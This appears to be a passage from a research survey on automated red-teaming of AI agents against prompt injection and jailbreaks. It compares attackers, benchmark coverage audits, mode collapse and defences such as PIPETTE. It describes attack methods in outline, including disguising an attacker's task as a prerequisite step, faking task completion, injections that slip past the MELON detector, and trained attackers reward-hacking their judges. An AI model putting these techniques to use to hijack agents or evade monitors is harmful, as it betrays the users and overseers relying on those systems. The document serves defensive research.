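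Geng and colleagues' results suggest that some of these detectors can be broken without such a strong writer. Strategy, with its ten rules and a model of 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 92% of cases against PromptGuard and 79% against PIGuard. The search with Gemini succeeded in 94% and 71%, respectively. The tasks and target models differ, and the versions of PromptGuard may also differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which attacker is better. But both attackers received feedback from the defence, and in both studies the fixed attacks did far worse.

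A low success rate can also come from a defence that blocks ordinary work. PIGuard was the strongest defence in the table for Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of normal tasks, down from 74% without a defence. In a more extreme case, Geng and colleagues found that a detector called Attention Tracker kept Strategy's success rate to 1% but reduced normal performance from 74% to 15%. Comparing attackers against such a defence shows little, because almost no attacks succeed, whichever attacker is used.

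### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants typed an injection into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was active. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants had a reason to keep looking for a shorter attack after the first one had worked.

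Nasr and colleagues report that participants broke every challenge. Their detailed results include several success rates of 0.0%, for example for GPT-5 both with and without the Protect AI detector. This is consistent with their claim only if those challenges had so few successes among many submissions that the rates rounded to zero.

The search and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), and the participants together succeeded in all 29. In the other nine, someone found an injection that the search had not found in 800 queries, so a failed search did not prove that the target was secure. Since both sides could write any text, the difference must come from other things, such as skill, the number of attackers and the effort each made.

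The number of attackers could explain much of the difference. The search ran once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. If each of 100 people independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to gain a lot from repeated runs too, because its results vary between runs.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. Participants may have put more effort into some scenarios than others. Based on these figures, a single run of the search is about as good as a committed contestant, and its disadvantage is mainly against a crowd.

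The contest is less useful for measuring the defences. Nasr and colleagues report the share of submissions that succeeded, which was often higher with a defence than without one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Spotlighting apparently raised it from 28.8% to 43.7%. These defences probably did not make the model so much easier to attack. Participants may have reused texts that had worked in another challenge, or sent many variants of a working text to save a few tokens. Such habits affect the success rate per submission but not whether anybody broke a challenge.

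### What the free writers wrote

The free-text search succeeded mostly with techniques that were already public. Nasr and colleagues found different encodings, languages, file formats and disguises in its attempts, but noticed no completely new strategy. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's. A structured attacker's menu could easily include that idea. The search added wording that fitted the particular task, with plausible names and reasons, which also made it hard for a detector to flag the text without flagging ordinary messages as well. They looked only "at a glance", so they may have missed something, but their description suggests that an attacker restricted to a list can have most of the ideas available and still produce much weaker attacks.

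The clearest exception came when Nasr and colleagues gave the rewriting model full knowledge of MELON's design and code. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search's success rate rose to 95%, from 76% without information about how the defence works. The model soon produced injections that take effect in the agent's real run and do nothing in MELON's second run. A general list of techniques is unlikely to include this one, because it is useful only against a defence that runs the agent twice. A designer who knew about MELON could add it, but only after someone had thought of it.

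A list of attacks can also rest on too narrow a definition of an attack. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, to make it answer wrongly. The planted text need not contain any instruction. This worked against SecAlign++ in 58% of cases, while Strategy succeeded in 8% on the same set of questions with its usual goals, such as showing a phishing link. The attacks differed in goal as well as text, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But a list of ways to phrase an instruction would not include this attack, and an attacker who can write anything but only wants to plant a link would have no reason to try it.

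The wording of an attack hardly matters against some defences. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted data, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their test cases. Before it saw the stranger's invitation, an email assistant of this kind would already have planned to read the calendar and write a summary, and nothing in the invitation could add a step. However, such an agent cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it has just read.

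## Audits of what attack lists and benchmarks leave out

A benchmark designer can also look for missing attacks without running any, by sorting published attacks into categories and checking which categories the benchmark contains. Three studies from 2026 did this. Each sorted attacks by different properties, so a benchmark can look broad in one study and narrow in another.

### A grid built from 932 papers

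Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, began with 932 papers from a public database of research on attacks against language models. They left out attacks on training, such as poisoned data, and processed the rest in three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed every specific, named attack in each paper, which gave 6,366 mentions.
2. Software and hand-written rules merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attacks. GCG alone appeared under 29 names.
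3. The system assigned each attack to a leaf, the smallest category in a tree of attack types. A language model chose the leaf in 95% of cases.

The researchers defined the leaves themselves, and the model only sorted attacks into them. Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The other 106 describe attacks that no paper in the collection mentions. The researchers knew of these from elsewhere or worked them out from what an attacker could do. One is an injection through a meeting invitation, as in the calendar example.

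They then placed every leaf in a grid, with the attacker's goals as rows and ways of attacking as columns. Each way of attacking is defined by the defence it gets around. For example, persuasion gets around safety training, and disguised text gets around input filters. The numbers below are leaf counts, and the words show which cells the benchmarks test.

| Goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
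|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, partly | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The main audit includes three benchmarks. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark with 18 attack methods, covers the four cells in the top row. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both cover the same two cells in the injection column. Together, the three benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells, or 4 excluding the two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

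The gap looks much smaller when counted by leaves, since the six cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because a cell may have few leaves only because few people have studied it. But counting cells gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as a cell with 125. The 80% figure also overstates coverage, since it treats a whole cell as covered once a benchmark tests something in it. For example, HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells.

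Of the 18 cells that no benchmark covers, 14 contain known attacks. The clearest gap is the bottom row. The published attack OverThink made models write up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. A judge that reads only the answers would record the attack as failed. To close this gap, a benchmark designer would have to add new moves to the menu and also measure tokens, time and cost.

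The last column matters less for many tests because some of its attacks change the model's internal activations, which a stranger who sends a calendar invitation cannot do. A benchmark for an email assistant can reasonably leave those attacks out. The same reason does not justify omitting injections that make a model write harmful content, which none of the six benchmarks tests.

The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. The grid has no leaves for stealing information by indirect injection, although two benchmarks test this. The researchers probably classified these attacks as tool hijacking. When two experts independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86%. Misplaced attacks would change the numbers in the grid, but the empty row and column would probably stay empty, because the researchers read each benchmark's documentation and mapped its methods by hand.

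### Nine properties of an injection

The grid puts almost all indirect injections against agents into one or two cells. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) divides them further. It classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system, because the same sentence can be an attack in one situation and a legitimate request in another. It uses nine dimensions, each with two categories. The categories in the last column need a more elaborate attack or extra features in the target, and benchmarks generally include them less often.

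| Dimension | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | From a source the system distrusts, such as a stranger | From a source it trusts, such as a colleague |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts contain parts of it |
| Presentation visibility | The user can see the text | The text is hidden, for instance in a web page's code |
| Instruction interpretability | A person can read it directly | It needs decoding or translation |
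| Conditionality | It always applies | It applies only if a stated condition holds |
| Agent state modification | It leaves no lasting change in the agent | It changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic relation | It has nothing to do with the user's task | It concerns the same subject |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes | It changes only the content of actions or answers |
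| Original-task completion | It disrupts the user's task | It leaves the task intact |

Nine dimensions with two categories each give 512 combinations, and the researchers wrote an example of each. To measure coverage, they looked at two dimensions at a time. The 36 pairs of dimensions have four combinations each, or 144 in total, and the nine benchmarks they examined miss 19 of these. The benchmarks miss 15 of the 36 combinations that join two categories from the last column (42%), but only 4 of the other 108 (4%).

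Benchmarks for unusual properties tend to specialise in one, so most of the gaps involve two at once. StepJack contains injections split across several texts, and DualView contains injections that reach trusted sources. Running both would not test an attack split across trusted sources. Real attacks combine such properties. In one demonstration, a researcher hid instructions in invisible characters inside an add-on that the user had installed and the agent trusted.

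Covering all the pairs is a weak standard, because six well-chosen combinations out of the 512 include all 144. Some gaps also take little work to fill, since software can encode an existing attack. Testing a lasting change is harder because it requires an agent with memory and a second session in which the change could take effect.

Large benchmarks can miss combinations as easily as small ones, because rewording a situation doesn't add a new combination. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attacks from a public contest, but they all belong to four scenarios with the same email assistant. Chang and colleagues classified the scenarios, not the individual texts.

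They also tested whether a gap in a benchmark can hide a model's weakness. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting with a randomly drawn attack, then had a language model rewrite the case so that the attack was conditional, concerned the user's topic and changed only content. Without added defences, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks but failed against 7 of the 40 variants (17.5%). GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 0% to 45%.

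Both sets were static, so adaptation does not explain the difference. The new goals may be easier. In one sample rewrite, an instruction to email all the user's files to the attacker became an instruction to add a line with the attacker's address to the answer. The researchers therefore do not claim that the new properties caused the higher rates. Still, the zero on the original 40 cases was weak evidence of security, as was GPT-5 Mini's zero under AgentDojo's fixed attack.

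### Do attacks fall into clusters?

A menu can cover a large space of texts only if that space has structure. If most successful injections are variations on a few dozen ways of building an attack, a menu with a good example of each, plus software to vary the wording, could cover most of the known space. If each successful attack instead depends on its own details, a menu of any practical length will miss most of them.

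Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, conjecture that successful attack texts cluster in dense regions separated by sparse gaps. All attacks in a region would share a construction, meaning the way the text is built, apart from what it requests and how it reaches the model. An attacker could move within a region by paraphrasing but would rarely cross a gap that way. They expect this clustering only if texts are represented in a way that captures construction, since ordinary similarity measures mostly reflect topic.

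To describe constructions, they made a taxonomy called PIAtlas with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class changes a different part of the injected text:

- the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions
- its apparent source, for example with a fake system message
- its legibility, for example by encoding it
- the reason to comply, such as a claim of authority
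- the situation, such as a role or a fictional world
- the form of the response, such as a ban on refusing

An attack can belong to several classes. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. On a sample of 300 records, its labels closely matched those the first author assigned without seeing the model's.

The test was whether software would sort the templates into similar groups without the labels. The researchers removed the attacker's request from each template. They then ran the remaining text through an encoder, with an instruction to represent how the text was built and not what it asked for. A standard method called k-means divided the results into 33 clusters, the number of techniques that occur in the labels. The score for agreement between clusters and labels was

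AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here, I is the information the clusters give about the labels, E is the amount expected by chance, and M is the maximum. A random grouping scores about 0, and one that matches the labels exactly scores 1.

| Grouping | AMI with the labels |
|---|---|
| Clusters, encoder told to represent construction | 0.51 |
| Clusters, same encoder without the instruction | 0.36 |
| Templates grouped by the benchmark they came from | 0.40 |

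The score of 0.51 is well above chance. It could not have reached 1, because the labels form 631 different sets of techniques and there were only 33 clusters. So software can detect some information about an attack's construction from its text, without labels. But grouping the templates by benchmark alone scores 0.40, since each benchmark reuses a few constructions. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 43% of the templates. Without it, the clusters score 0.37 and the grouping by benchmark scores 0.32.

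The clusters mostly separate the house styles of different benchmarks, and then the ways attacks are constructed within each style. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same set of techniques shared a cluster in 98% of cases, compared with 39% for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, templates with the same set shared a cluster in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 15% for random pairs.

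There is even less evidence for the gaps. K-means always produces the specified number of clusters, whether or not there are gaps between them. The silhouette, a score that approaches 1 when clusters are far apart and 0 when they touch, was 0.12. The researchers also tried HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and determines their number itself, and it found two. Such methods often work poorly on data with this many dimensions, so the result does not refute the conjecture, but two is far fewer than the dozens of regions that a menu of techniques would need.

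The conjecture is also about successful attacks, but the test used benchmark templates whether or not they worked. Many of these templates look alike because they were generated from the same pattern. ASB's 2,000 templates, for example, combine 400 tool names with a handful of wordings. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to collect successful attacks by many independent writers against the same target and check whether attacks with the same construction still cluster together. Until then, whether the attack space is clustered remains an open question.

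### What the categories say about menus

Damianakis and Psounis give further evidence that a short list of categories can cover many attacks. They compared the six classes in PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and none required a seventh class. This is a weak test because their rules put any injection that fits no other class under the first one, manipulation of the instruction, which appears in 99% of the benchmark templates. The six classes can therefore cover almost any attack, but they don't show a designer which techniques to put on a menu.

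The classes are more useful for comparing sources. AgentDojo's templates use four of the six, and ASB's use two. The researchers also labelled 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, whose contestants could adapt to the assistant's defences.

| Share of templates using the class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent source | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility | 5% | 69% |
| Reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
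| Situation | 14% | 4% |

The contest covers a broad range of attack constructions, though it looked narrow by scenario. Five of the six construction classes each appear in at least 5% of its templates. Contestants disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers do. Only about 2% of the contest's distinct submissions achieved their goal, so the sample shows what people tried rather than what worked. It comes from a single contest, but it suggests that a benchmark can contain the right kinds of attack in the wrong proportions. The open-ended search by Nasr and colleagues also succeeded mostly with known ideas.

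A menu of constructions would still miss some real attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found no more than three classes in each of 13 publicly disclosed incidents. In many of these, the decisive factor was how the text was delivered, such as being hidden in a web page's code. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery. The nine dimensions cover hidden text under visibility but do not distinguish a claim of authority from a claim of urgency. A designer who wants a broad menu needs both kinds of audit, and could sort FAR.AI's 67 primitives by construction to see which techniques are missing from that list.

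### Only known attacks count

All three audits measure coverage against attacks already described. A benchmark that filled every category would cover the known kinds of attack, but its score would give no direct evidence about unknown ones. The lists of known kinds are also incomplete. An expert checked 13 papers by hand and found that the model used by Iyer and colleagues had identified 76 of 85 attacks. All nine it missed were lesser-known.

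Reasoning can extend an audit a little beyond published attacks, as with the 106 leaves without a paper and the 512 written combinations. But both recombine or extend properties that researchers already knew to look for. Chang and colleagues do not claim that their nine dimensions are complete, and suggest that agents that handle images or pass messages to one another may need more.

There is some indirect evidence about how much is missing. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against an independent survey and found that it lacked 18 of the survey's 26 relevant papers, but their taxonomy already had a place for every technique in those 18 because other papers had cited them. This is less reassuring because many of the taxonomy's leaves are broad. Sixty hold at least ten different techniques each, and one holds 126, so a new attack can easily fit an old leaf. Papers from the first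 half of 2026 presented 357 attacks as new, about a fifth of all the attacks they mentioned.

A new attack can also belong to a category that benchmarks already cover. The injection that defeated MELON by acting only in the agent's real run was an indirect injection that hijacked tools. AgentDojo had covered that cell of the grid since 2024, so the audit would have reported no gap there even before anyone thought of the attack.

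## What free text does to measurement

A free-text attacker can write attacks that fit none of the categories in those audits. But an attacker rewarded only for success earns nothing extra for finding a second kind of attack that works, so training often leads to mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats a few attacks in different words. Its success rate can keep rising while the test reveals fewer kinds of weakness.

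### More successes, a weaker defence

Developers also use an attacker's successes to harden an agent, which means training it to ignore injections like those that worked. For this purpose, variety may matter more than the success rate. In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. RL-Hammer and PISmith, the trained free writers described earlier, attacked an undefended agent during 250 training steps. The test cases were 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The researchers kept every injection that worked.
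2. They trained a fresh copy of the agent on each collection, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
3. They tested each hardened agent on 40 AgentDojo cases against three attacks that it had not met in training. These were TAP, the genetic search by Nasr and colleagues, and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a chat.

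On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training pairs and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three unseen attacks against each hardened agent. The last column is for the researchers' own attacker, described below.

| Agent and training method | Hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE's |
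|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four rows. But with 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 points, and RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two cases in every row except the first. In the first row, they differ by eight cases, or 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The Llama rows also provide little evidence about the effect of training success, because the two attackers had similar rates on that model (25.18% and 27.32%).

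Some of the gap in the first row may arise because the agent hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks became less able to complete tasks of any kind, including injected ones. It completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the agent hardened on PISmith's attacks and 61.9% for the agent before hardening. The experiment therefore does not establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training material, only that an attacker with twice the training success does not necessarily produce a more robust agent.

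### Different words, the same strategy

He et al. suspect that PISmith used a few strategies on more tasks. They use "strategy" to mean a way of drawing the agent away from the user's task, such as pretending the task is already finished.

Both attackers have ways to encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer tried rewarding injections that share few word sequences, or whose embeddings (the vectors representing their meaning) are far apart. It reports that the attacker earned the reward by changing letter case and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. In the calendar example, two entries could both pretend that the summary is finished but name different people, companies and addresses. Software would treat these texts as different, although the strategy is the same.

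PISmith's bonus for varied word choice doesn't necessarily change the attacker's strategy either. The bonus also shrinks once enough injections succeed, so the attacker gets less reward for exploring when it has found an attack it can repeat.

### Narrowing over 24 rounds of training

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this process in jailbreak attacks. In each round, a language model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The only reward was a classifier's verdict on the target's answers. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies or examples.

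Tava ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, the co-trained version, the target also learned from successful attacks after every second round. In the second, the target stayed frozen. The third was the co-trained version with the attacker's learning rate halved.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every round. Attack diversity retention compares their spread with that of the untrained attacker:

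retention after round u = Σ d(u) / Σ d(0)

Here d is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, and the sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start, and 0.5 means they are half as far apart.

| | Frozen target | Co-trained target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after round 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
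| Retention after round 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after round 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |
| Training attacks sharing one four-word opening, rounds 21–24 | 80–92% | 83–88% | 62–77% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. By round 24, at least one of the eight attacks on each request succeeded in all three versions. A benchmark that reported success within eight tries would therefore give each attacker a perfect score and would not show the narrowing.

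A measure of wording would not have detected it either. Apart from the opening, attacks on the same request shared few three-word sequences, and their average difference by this measure hardly changed during training. This fits He and colleagues' explanation of why rewards for wording fail.

Tava suggests that the narrowing may come from rewarding success alone. In all 72 updates from three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, an attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Training on success could cause repetition by making the attacker more likely to write attacks like those that had already worked. But Tava did not test this by changing the reward, or measure whether the updates made particular attacks more likely.

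Each version ran only once, so the exact differences between them are uncertain. The frozen and co-trained versions had identical settings for the first two rounds, yet their retention differed by 0.16 after the second. Three earlier co-trained runs had retention between 0.70 and 0.76 after round 12, so the new run's 0.891 may be unusually high. Longer attacks also account for some of the decline, and adjusting for length raises the final figures to 0.57, 0.68 and 0.84, in the order of the table. The evidence that all three attackers narrowed is stronger than the evidence for how much the frozen target mattered.

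### Learning to fool the judge

An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts also learns from the judge's mistakes. Suppose 1% of attacks really succeed, and the judge recognises all of them but also marks 2% of the failures as successes. About two-thirds of the rewards then go to failed attacks. If certain phrases cause these errors, training will make those phrases more common, and the recorded success rate will rise even though the target is no more vulnerable than before.

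A structured attacker can also exploit a judge's errors, as Zymet and colleagues' bandit may have done when it chose among harmful requests. But it can use only the combinations on its list, whereas a free-text attacker can keep changing the wording until the judge makes a mistake.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), provides some evidence of this. It used goals from garak, an open-source testing tool with a separate detector for each kind of misbehaviour. Many of the detectors are simple programs that look for patterns in the reply. In early experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on a single goal, with the detector's output as the reward. The attacks were usually simpler and showed more reward hacking, in which the attacker earns the reward without achieving the goal.

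In their main experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained on many goals and used a language model as judge, with a written rubric for each goal. They found no significant reward hacking. Since the number of goals and the type of judge changed together, either could be the reason. They describe the difference only briefly in the main text and do not report how often the hacking occurred.

Their success rates also depend on the scoring. Training raised success from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, as scored by rubrics, but from 21% to 29% on new goals, as scored by garak's detectors. The gain may have been smaller because the new goals were harder, but it could also be that the attacker had partly learned to satisfy the rubrics.

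The detectors can miss an unexpected way of achieving the goal, or count a refusal as a success because it is worded in an unfamiliar way. All the attackers scored zero on some new goals, but these scores are not evidence that the target is secure. The software that prepared the attackers' instructions had changed the goals, so the detector was checking for something the attackers were not trying to do.

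Long conversations give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, introduced DialTree, an attacker that learns to plan conversations of up to five turns. They warn that its reward cannot be verified the way a reward in mathematics or programming can, because it comes from an imperfect safety classifier. DialTree receives the reward if the classifier scores any answer in the conversation above 0.5, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each turn, as it does with each repeated try.

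DialTree averaged 81.5% success against twelve models after training against only one small model, so it must have learned more than that model's peculiarities. But those successes could still include judging errors, because a classifier could misjudge an answer whichever model wrote it.

Training can go wrong even when the verdict is correct. DialTree has to label its private plan and its message to the target so that software can tell them apart. At first, almost all of its output had the right format, but during training the invalid share rose above 70%. Guo and colleagues think that each failed attack lowered the probability of every token in it, including the labels, which had nothing to do with the failure. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem. They solved the formatting problem by exempting the labels from the penalty.

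AgentDojo checks what the agent did, which is less error-prone than classifying what it said. But checking actions does not prevent mode collapse. In PIPETTE, success also depended on whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, and the attackers still appeared to repeat a few strategies.

### Recovering the structure afterwards

Researchers can let the attacker write freely and identify its strategies later. PIPETTE does this with dictionary learning, a method that describes many items as combinations of a few reusable components. In PIPETTE, these components are attack strategies, and the attacker earns a reward for using strategies that are not yet in the dictionary. The procedure has six steps:

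1. A language model reads each successful injection and lists its strategies. For each one, it quotes the relevant passage and explains how the passage redirects the agent, without mentioning the particular task.
2. An encoder turns every explanation into a vector of length 1.
3. Software finds 32 component vectors from which it can rebuild the explanations, using only a few components for each.
4. A language model names and describes each component, based on the explanations that contribute most to it. Software then merges components with nearly the same description.
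5. For each new injection, software finds the components that best rebuild its explanation and passes the top five to another language model. This grader decides, on a scale from 1 to 5, how completely they explain the injection.
6. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old explanations and adds those of successful injections that the old dictionary explained poorly.

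In the third step, the software minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the explanations, D contains the components, and Γ gives the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second is the total size of the amounts times a constant α, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without it, every explanation could be a mixture of all 32 components, which would be hard to interpret.

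Suppose vectors have three numbers and the dictionary has two components. *Task finished* is (1, 0, 0), and *workflow note*, which disguises the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own task list, is (0, 1, 0). An explanation at (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second, so the dictionary covers it. For an explanation at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the software's closest match is 0.6 of *task finished*. The remainder, (0, 0, 0.8), lies in a direction that neither component covers.

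The grader then compares the parts of the injection with the descriptions of the components. Essential parts count 2 points and others 1. Say the injection pretends that the task is finished (essential), uses polite wording (not essential), and takes effect only under a certain condition (essential). If the dictionary covers everything except the condition, the injection gets 3 of 5 points, or 60%, which means a grade of 2. The grader takes off one more because an essential part is missing, leaving 1. The Explainability Score rescales the grade to run from 0 to 1:

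Explainability Score = (grade − 1) / 4

The score here is 0. A successful attack earns a coverage reward of 1 minus the score, and a failed attack earns 0. The new injection therefore earns 1 if it works, while a repeat of known strategies gets a grade of 5 and earns nothing.

Now suppose the attacker writes six injections for the same case and all succeed, five with known strategies and one with the new condition. If success were the only reward, every injection would earn the average reward, and the attacker would learn nothing. The coverage reward is 0 for each of the five known strategies and 1 for the new one, with an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The new injection gets a weight of (1 − 0.17) / 0.37, or about 2.2, and each of the others gets about −0.4. PIPETTE halves these weights before adding them to the weights for success and correct format. Training therefore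 favours the new strategy until the next dictionary includes it and the reward disappears.

### What the extra variety gained

Although PIPETTE rewards its attacker for new strategies, the attacker still succeeded on 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith's. Agents hardened on PIPETTE's attacks were also the most robust in every row of the table above, with attacks succeeding in three to six fewer of the 40 cases than against the next best agent. The Qwen agent hardened on them with reinforcement learning still completed 59.8% of ordinary tasks, more than the one hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks, so the lower attack success against it does not simply reflect a greater loss of ability.

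He and colleagues also measured whether each attacker's strategies could explain ChatInject, which none of them had seen. They built a series of dictionaries from each attacker's successes, adding 25 training steps at a time. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first 50 steps.

A fall is odd, because each dictionary was built from all the successes used for the previous one, plus new ones. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rare ones when the software chose the dictionary's components. If so, the score reflects how often the attacker used a strategy as well as whether the attacker found it. The test also covers only one family of attacks, and nobody has checked the grader against human judgements.

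The robustness gains may not come from the coverage reward alone. PIPETTE's attacker trained on twelve task pairs per step and its rivals on four, so over 250 steps it had 3,000 encounters with task pairs while each rival had 1,000. It also trained on several simple fixed attacks before its main training. A run with the same settings but no coverage reward would separate these causes, but the paper does not report one.

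The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent in a new way. TAP and the genetic search succeeded against it in 0% to 10% of cases on three models, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% without a defence. These searches had about 250 attempts per case, but a model of only 4 billion parameters wrote their attacks.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes a comparison with the coverage reward switched off. The paper introduced a defence called RETA, which has a similar dictionary. The group first tried hardening an agent on RL-Hammer's attacks, which concentrated on two templates, together with fixed ones. Training on this narrow set helped overall, lowering the average success rate over five unseen families of attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. However, the success rate of one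 unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, which the paper presents as a failure to generalise.

They then trained one attacker with the dictionary reward and one without it. After every 50 steps, they hardened a new agent on the latest attacks and tested it with ChatInject. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% at the first test to 20% at the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support the method, but the final difference is only 5 points, and the attacker without the reward had already produced an equally robust agent after its first 50 steps. The 30-point difference at the first test also suggests that single runs can vary a lot.

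In another comparison, the genetic search succeeded 50% of the time against an agent hardened on fixed attacks, and 17.5% of the time against one trained on attacks from the attacker with the dictionary reward. This difference shows the value of the generated attacks as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The complete RETA defence, which also trains the agent to check its actions against the user's task, reduced the average success of six adaptive attacks to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. RETA and PIPETTE share their authors and much of their design, so neither independently confirms the other.

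Rewards for variety can also disrupt training. When Padmakumar and colleagues added one, some attackers became more varied and more successful on new goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. RETA's formula also rewarded unfamiliar attacks that failed, which is a possible loophole. PIPETTE rewards unfamiliar attacks only when they succeed, so an attacker can't increase its reward by writing nonsense.

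### Labels and causes

A dictionary can show which strategies an attacker used, but not which of them made the attacks work. PIPETTE's dictionary includes only successful injections, so it offers no comparison with failures. Suppose that 90 of 100 successful injections falsely state that the user's task is finished, and that 900 of 1,000 failed injections do the same. Injections then succeeded at the same rate, 9.1%, with the strategy (90 of 990) and without it (10 of 110), even though the successes alone would make it look decisive.

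Labelling the failures would let a tester calculate each strategy's marginal lift, but the attacker did not choose its strategies at random. In Tava's runs, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than the others. The records cannot show whether the opening helps or the attacker writes that kind of attack better because it has had more practice.

Measured variety can also depend on how broad the labels are. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of labelled strategies became more even during training, while attacks with the same label became more alike. Variety would therefore seem to increase if measured by counting labels, but to decrease if measured by comparing texts within each label.

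To find out what caused a success, a tester still has to restore the mailbox and run the attack with and without one component. The tester can use the dictionary to choose which components to test. To estimate a strategy's effect across many free-text attacks, the tester could instruct the writer to use the strategy in a random half of them and avoid it in the rest. The writer may change other things when it follows the instruction, so the tester also has to check that the two halves differ mainly in that strategy.

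## Attackers that choose from a list and write freely

A tester can also fix the label before anyone writes the attack. One part of the attacker picks a strategy or a location from a list, and another part writes the text. In the calendar example, the first part might pick "pose as a colleague", and the second would write the colleague's message. Zymet and colleagues' bandit already works this way. It picks a pair, and a language model turns that pair into an attack. Such designs could let testers attribute results to the listed choices, as they can with a menu, without losing the attacks that only a free writer would find. How well they do this depends on which choices come from the list and which are left to the writer.

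### A planner and a writer

*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) trains a two-level attacker, made up of a planner and a writer, for jailbreak conversations. The planner reads the conversation and the harmful request, and produces a guide for the next message. The writer uses the conversation and the guide to write that message, without seeing the request directly.

The template planner picks one of ten guides and fills in the topic. Eight guides give the writer a persona, such as a journalist or a concerned parent, and two have the writer ask the target to clarify or explain its answers. The free planner writes its own guide in fewer than 25 tokens.

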